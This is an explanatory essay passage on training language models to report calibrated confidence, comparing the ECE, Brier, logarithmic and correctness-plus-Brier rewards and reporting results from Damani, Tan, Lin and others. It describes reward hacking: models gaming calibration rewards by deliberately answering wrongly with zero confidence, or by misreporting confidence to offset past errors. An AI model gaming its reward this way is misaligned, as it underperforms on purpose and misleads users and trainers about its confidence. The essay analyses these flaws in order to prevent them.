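If training can make a model overconfident, one remedy is to reward calibration. The ECE is a poor reward because a model can bring it to zero by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help users find the wrong answers.

A model trained to lower its ECE could also do so in worse ways. It could give an absurd answer to every question with zero confidence, which would bring both its ECE and its accuracy to zero. It could also offset past errors by deliberately misreporting its confidence, as forecasters can when they play against an opponent.

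Scoring each answer separately prevents this kind of balancing, but a poorly chosen formula can still reward miscalibration. Sahoo suggests subtracting |q − y| from the reward, where q is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This would encourage overconfidence, even though it resembles the gap in the ECE. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, reporting 0.60 brings an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while reporting 1 brings an average penalty of 0.40. For any answer more likely right than wrong, reporting 100 per cent confidence gives the lowest average penalty.

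### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is proper. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when q equals p, so any misreport raises the expected penalty. Unlike Sahoo's penalty, this one squares the error. In the example above, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.60 and 0.40 for reporting certainty.

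The second term creates a new problem when the model also chooses the answer, because it is 0.24 for an answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right and zero for one that is certain to be wrong. A model trained on the Brier score alone therefore does best on hard questions by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

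Damani and colleagues remove the incentive by adding the ordinary reward for correctness:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

With an accurate confidence report, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². This always increases with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting the true probability. The balance between the two parts matters, as does the choice of scoring rule. These are the average rewards for an accurate report:

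| Chance the answer is right | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + twice Brier | Correctness + logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. It is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit, and a fixed reward for correctness can't outweigh them. Under the last column's reward, a model does better by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

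Tan, Lin and colleagues work out which rewards are safe from this. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An accurate report is the best report if the slopes of the two functions satisfy

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0$$

The incentive to answer wrongly disappears if the reward for a right answer is also at least as high as the reward for a wrong one as confidence approaches zero. The plain Brier combination just meets this condition, because both rewards approach zero. Doubling the Brier term lowers the reward for an unconfident right answer to −1, and the logarithmic score lowers it without limit, so both fail the condition.

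Kalai and colleagues proposed a quiz that gives an equivalent way to build such rewards. A right answer earns 1, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Averaging the scores from many such quizzes with different thresholds produces a proper scoring rule, and giving threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) produces exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

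Tan, Lin and colleagues report that models trained on vulnerable rewards did learn in practice to answer some questions wrongly, while models trained on the safe rewards resisted this. The safe rewards differ in which mistakes they penalise more, and models trained on them tended towards overconfidence or underconfidence depending on which one was used.

### What training on these rewards achieves

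In Damani and colleagues' results, adding the Brier term reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model's AUROC rose to 0.69, so it was not simply reporting its average accuracy every time. But it still did not separate right answers from wrong ones very well. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for a constant forecast at its own accuracy, giving a Brier skill score of only about 0.11.

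The model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence figure, so the analysis, rather than the reward, might have caused the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness and removing it from the one trained for calibration. The first still had an ECE of 0.34 and the second had 0.09, so the reward mattered much more than the analysis.

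*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports improving both accuracy and calibration, using a different training objective and two small mathematics models. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward by having the model state confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

Calibration transferred only partly to unfamiliar questions. On the six new sets, the ECE was 0.21, down from 0.40 before training but still large. Damani and colleagues also asked the model the same questions many times and added up its confidence in the different answers, only one of which could be right. The totals were close to 100 per cent on HotpotQA but often exceeded that on other sets, as in the debates where both sides expected to win.

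None of these tests included a persuader. A proper scoring rule makes accurate confidence the best policy on average over the conversations used in training, but it does not guarantee accurate confidence in conversations that a persuader chooses later. A developer could include arguments in the training and score the model's confidence after every turn, but the result would depend on which answers users disputed. If 90 per cent of the disputed answers in training were right, the model would do best by staying about 90 per cent confident in disputed answers. If only half of the answers that later users disputed were right, the same policy would make the model 40 points overconfident.
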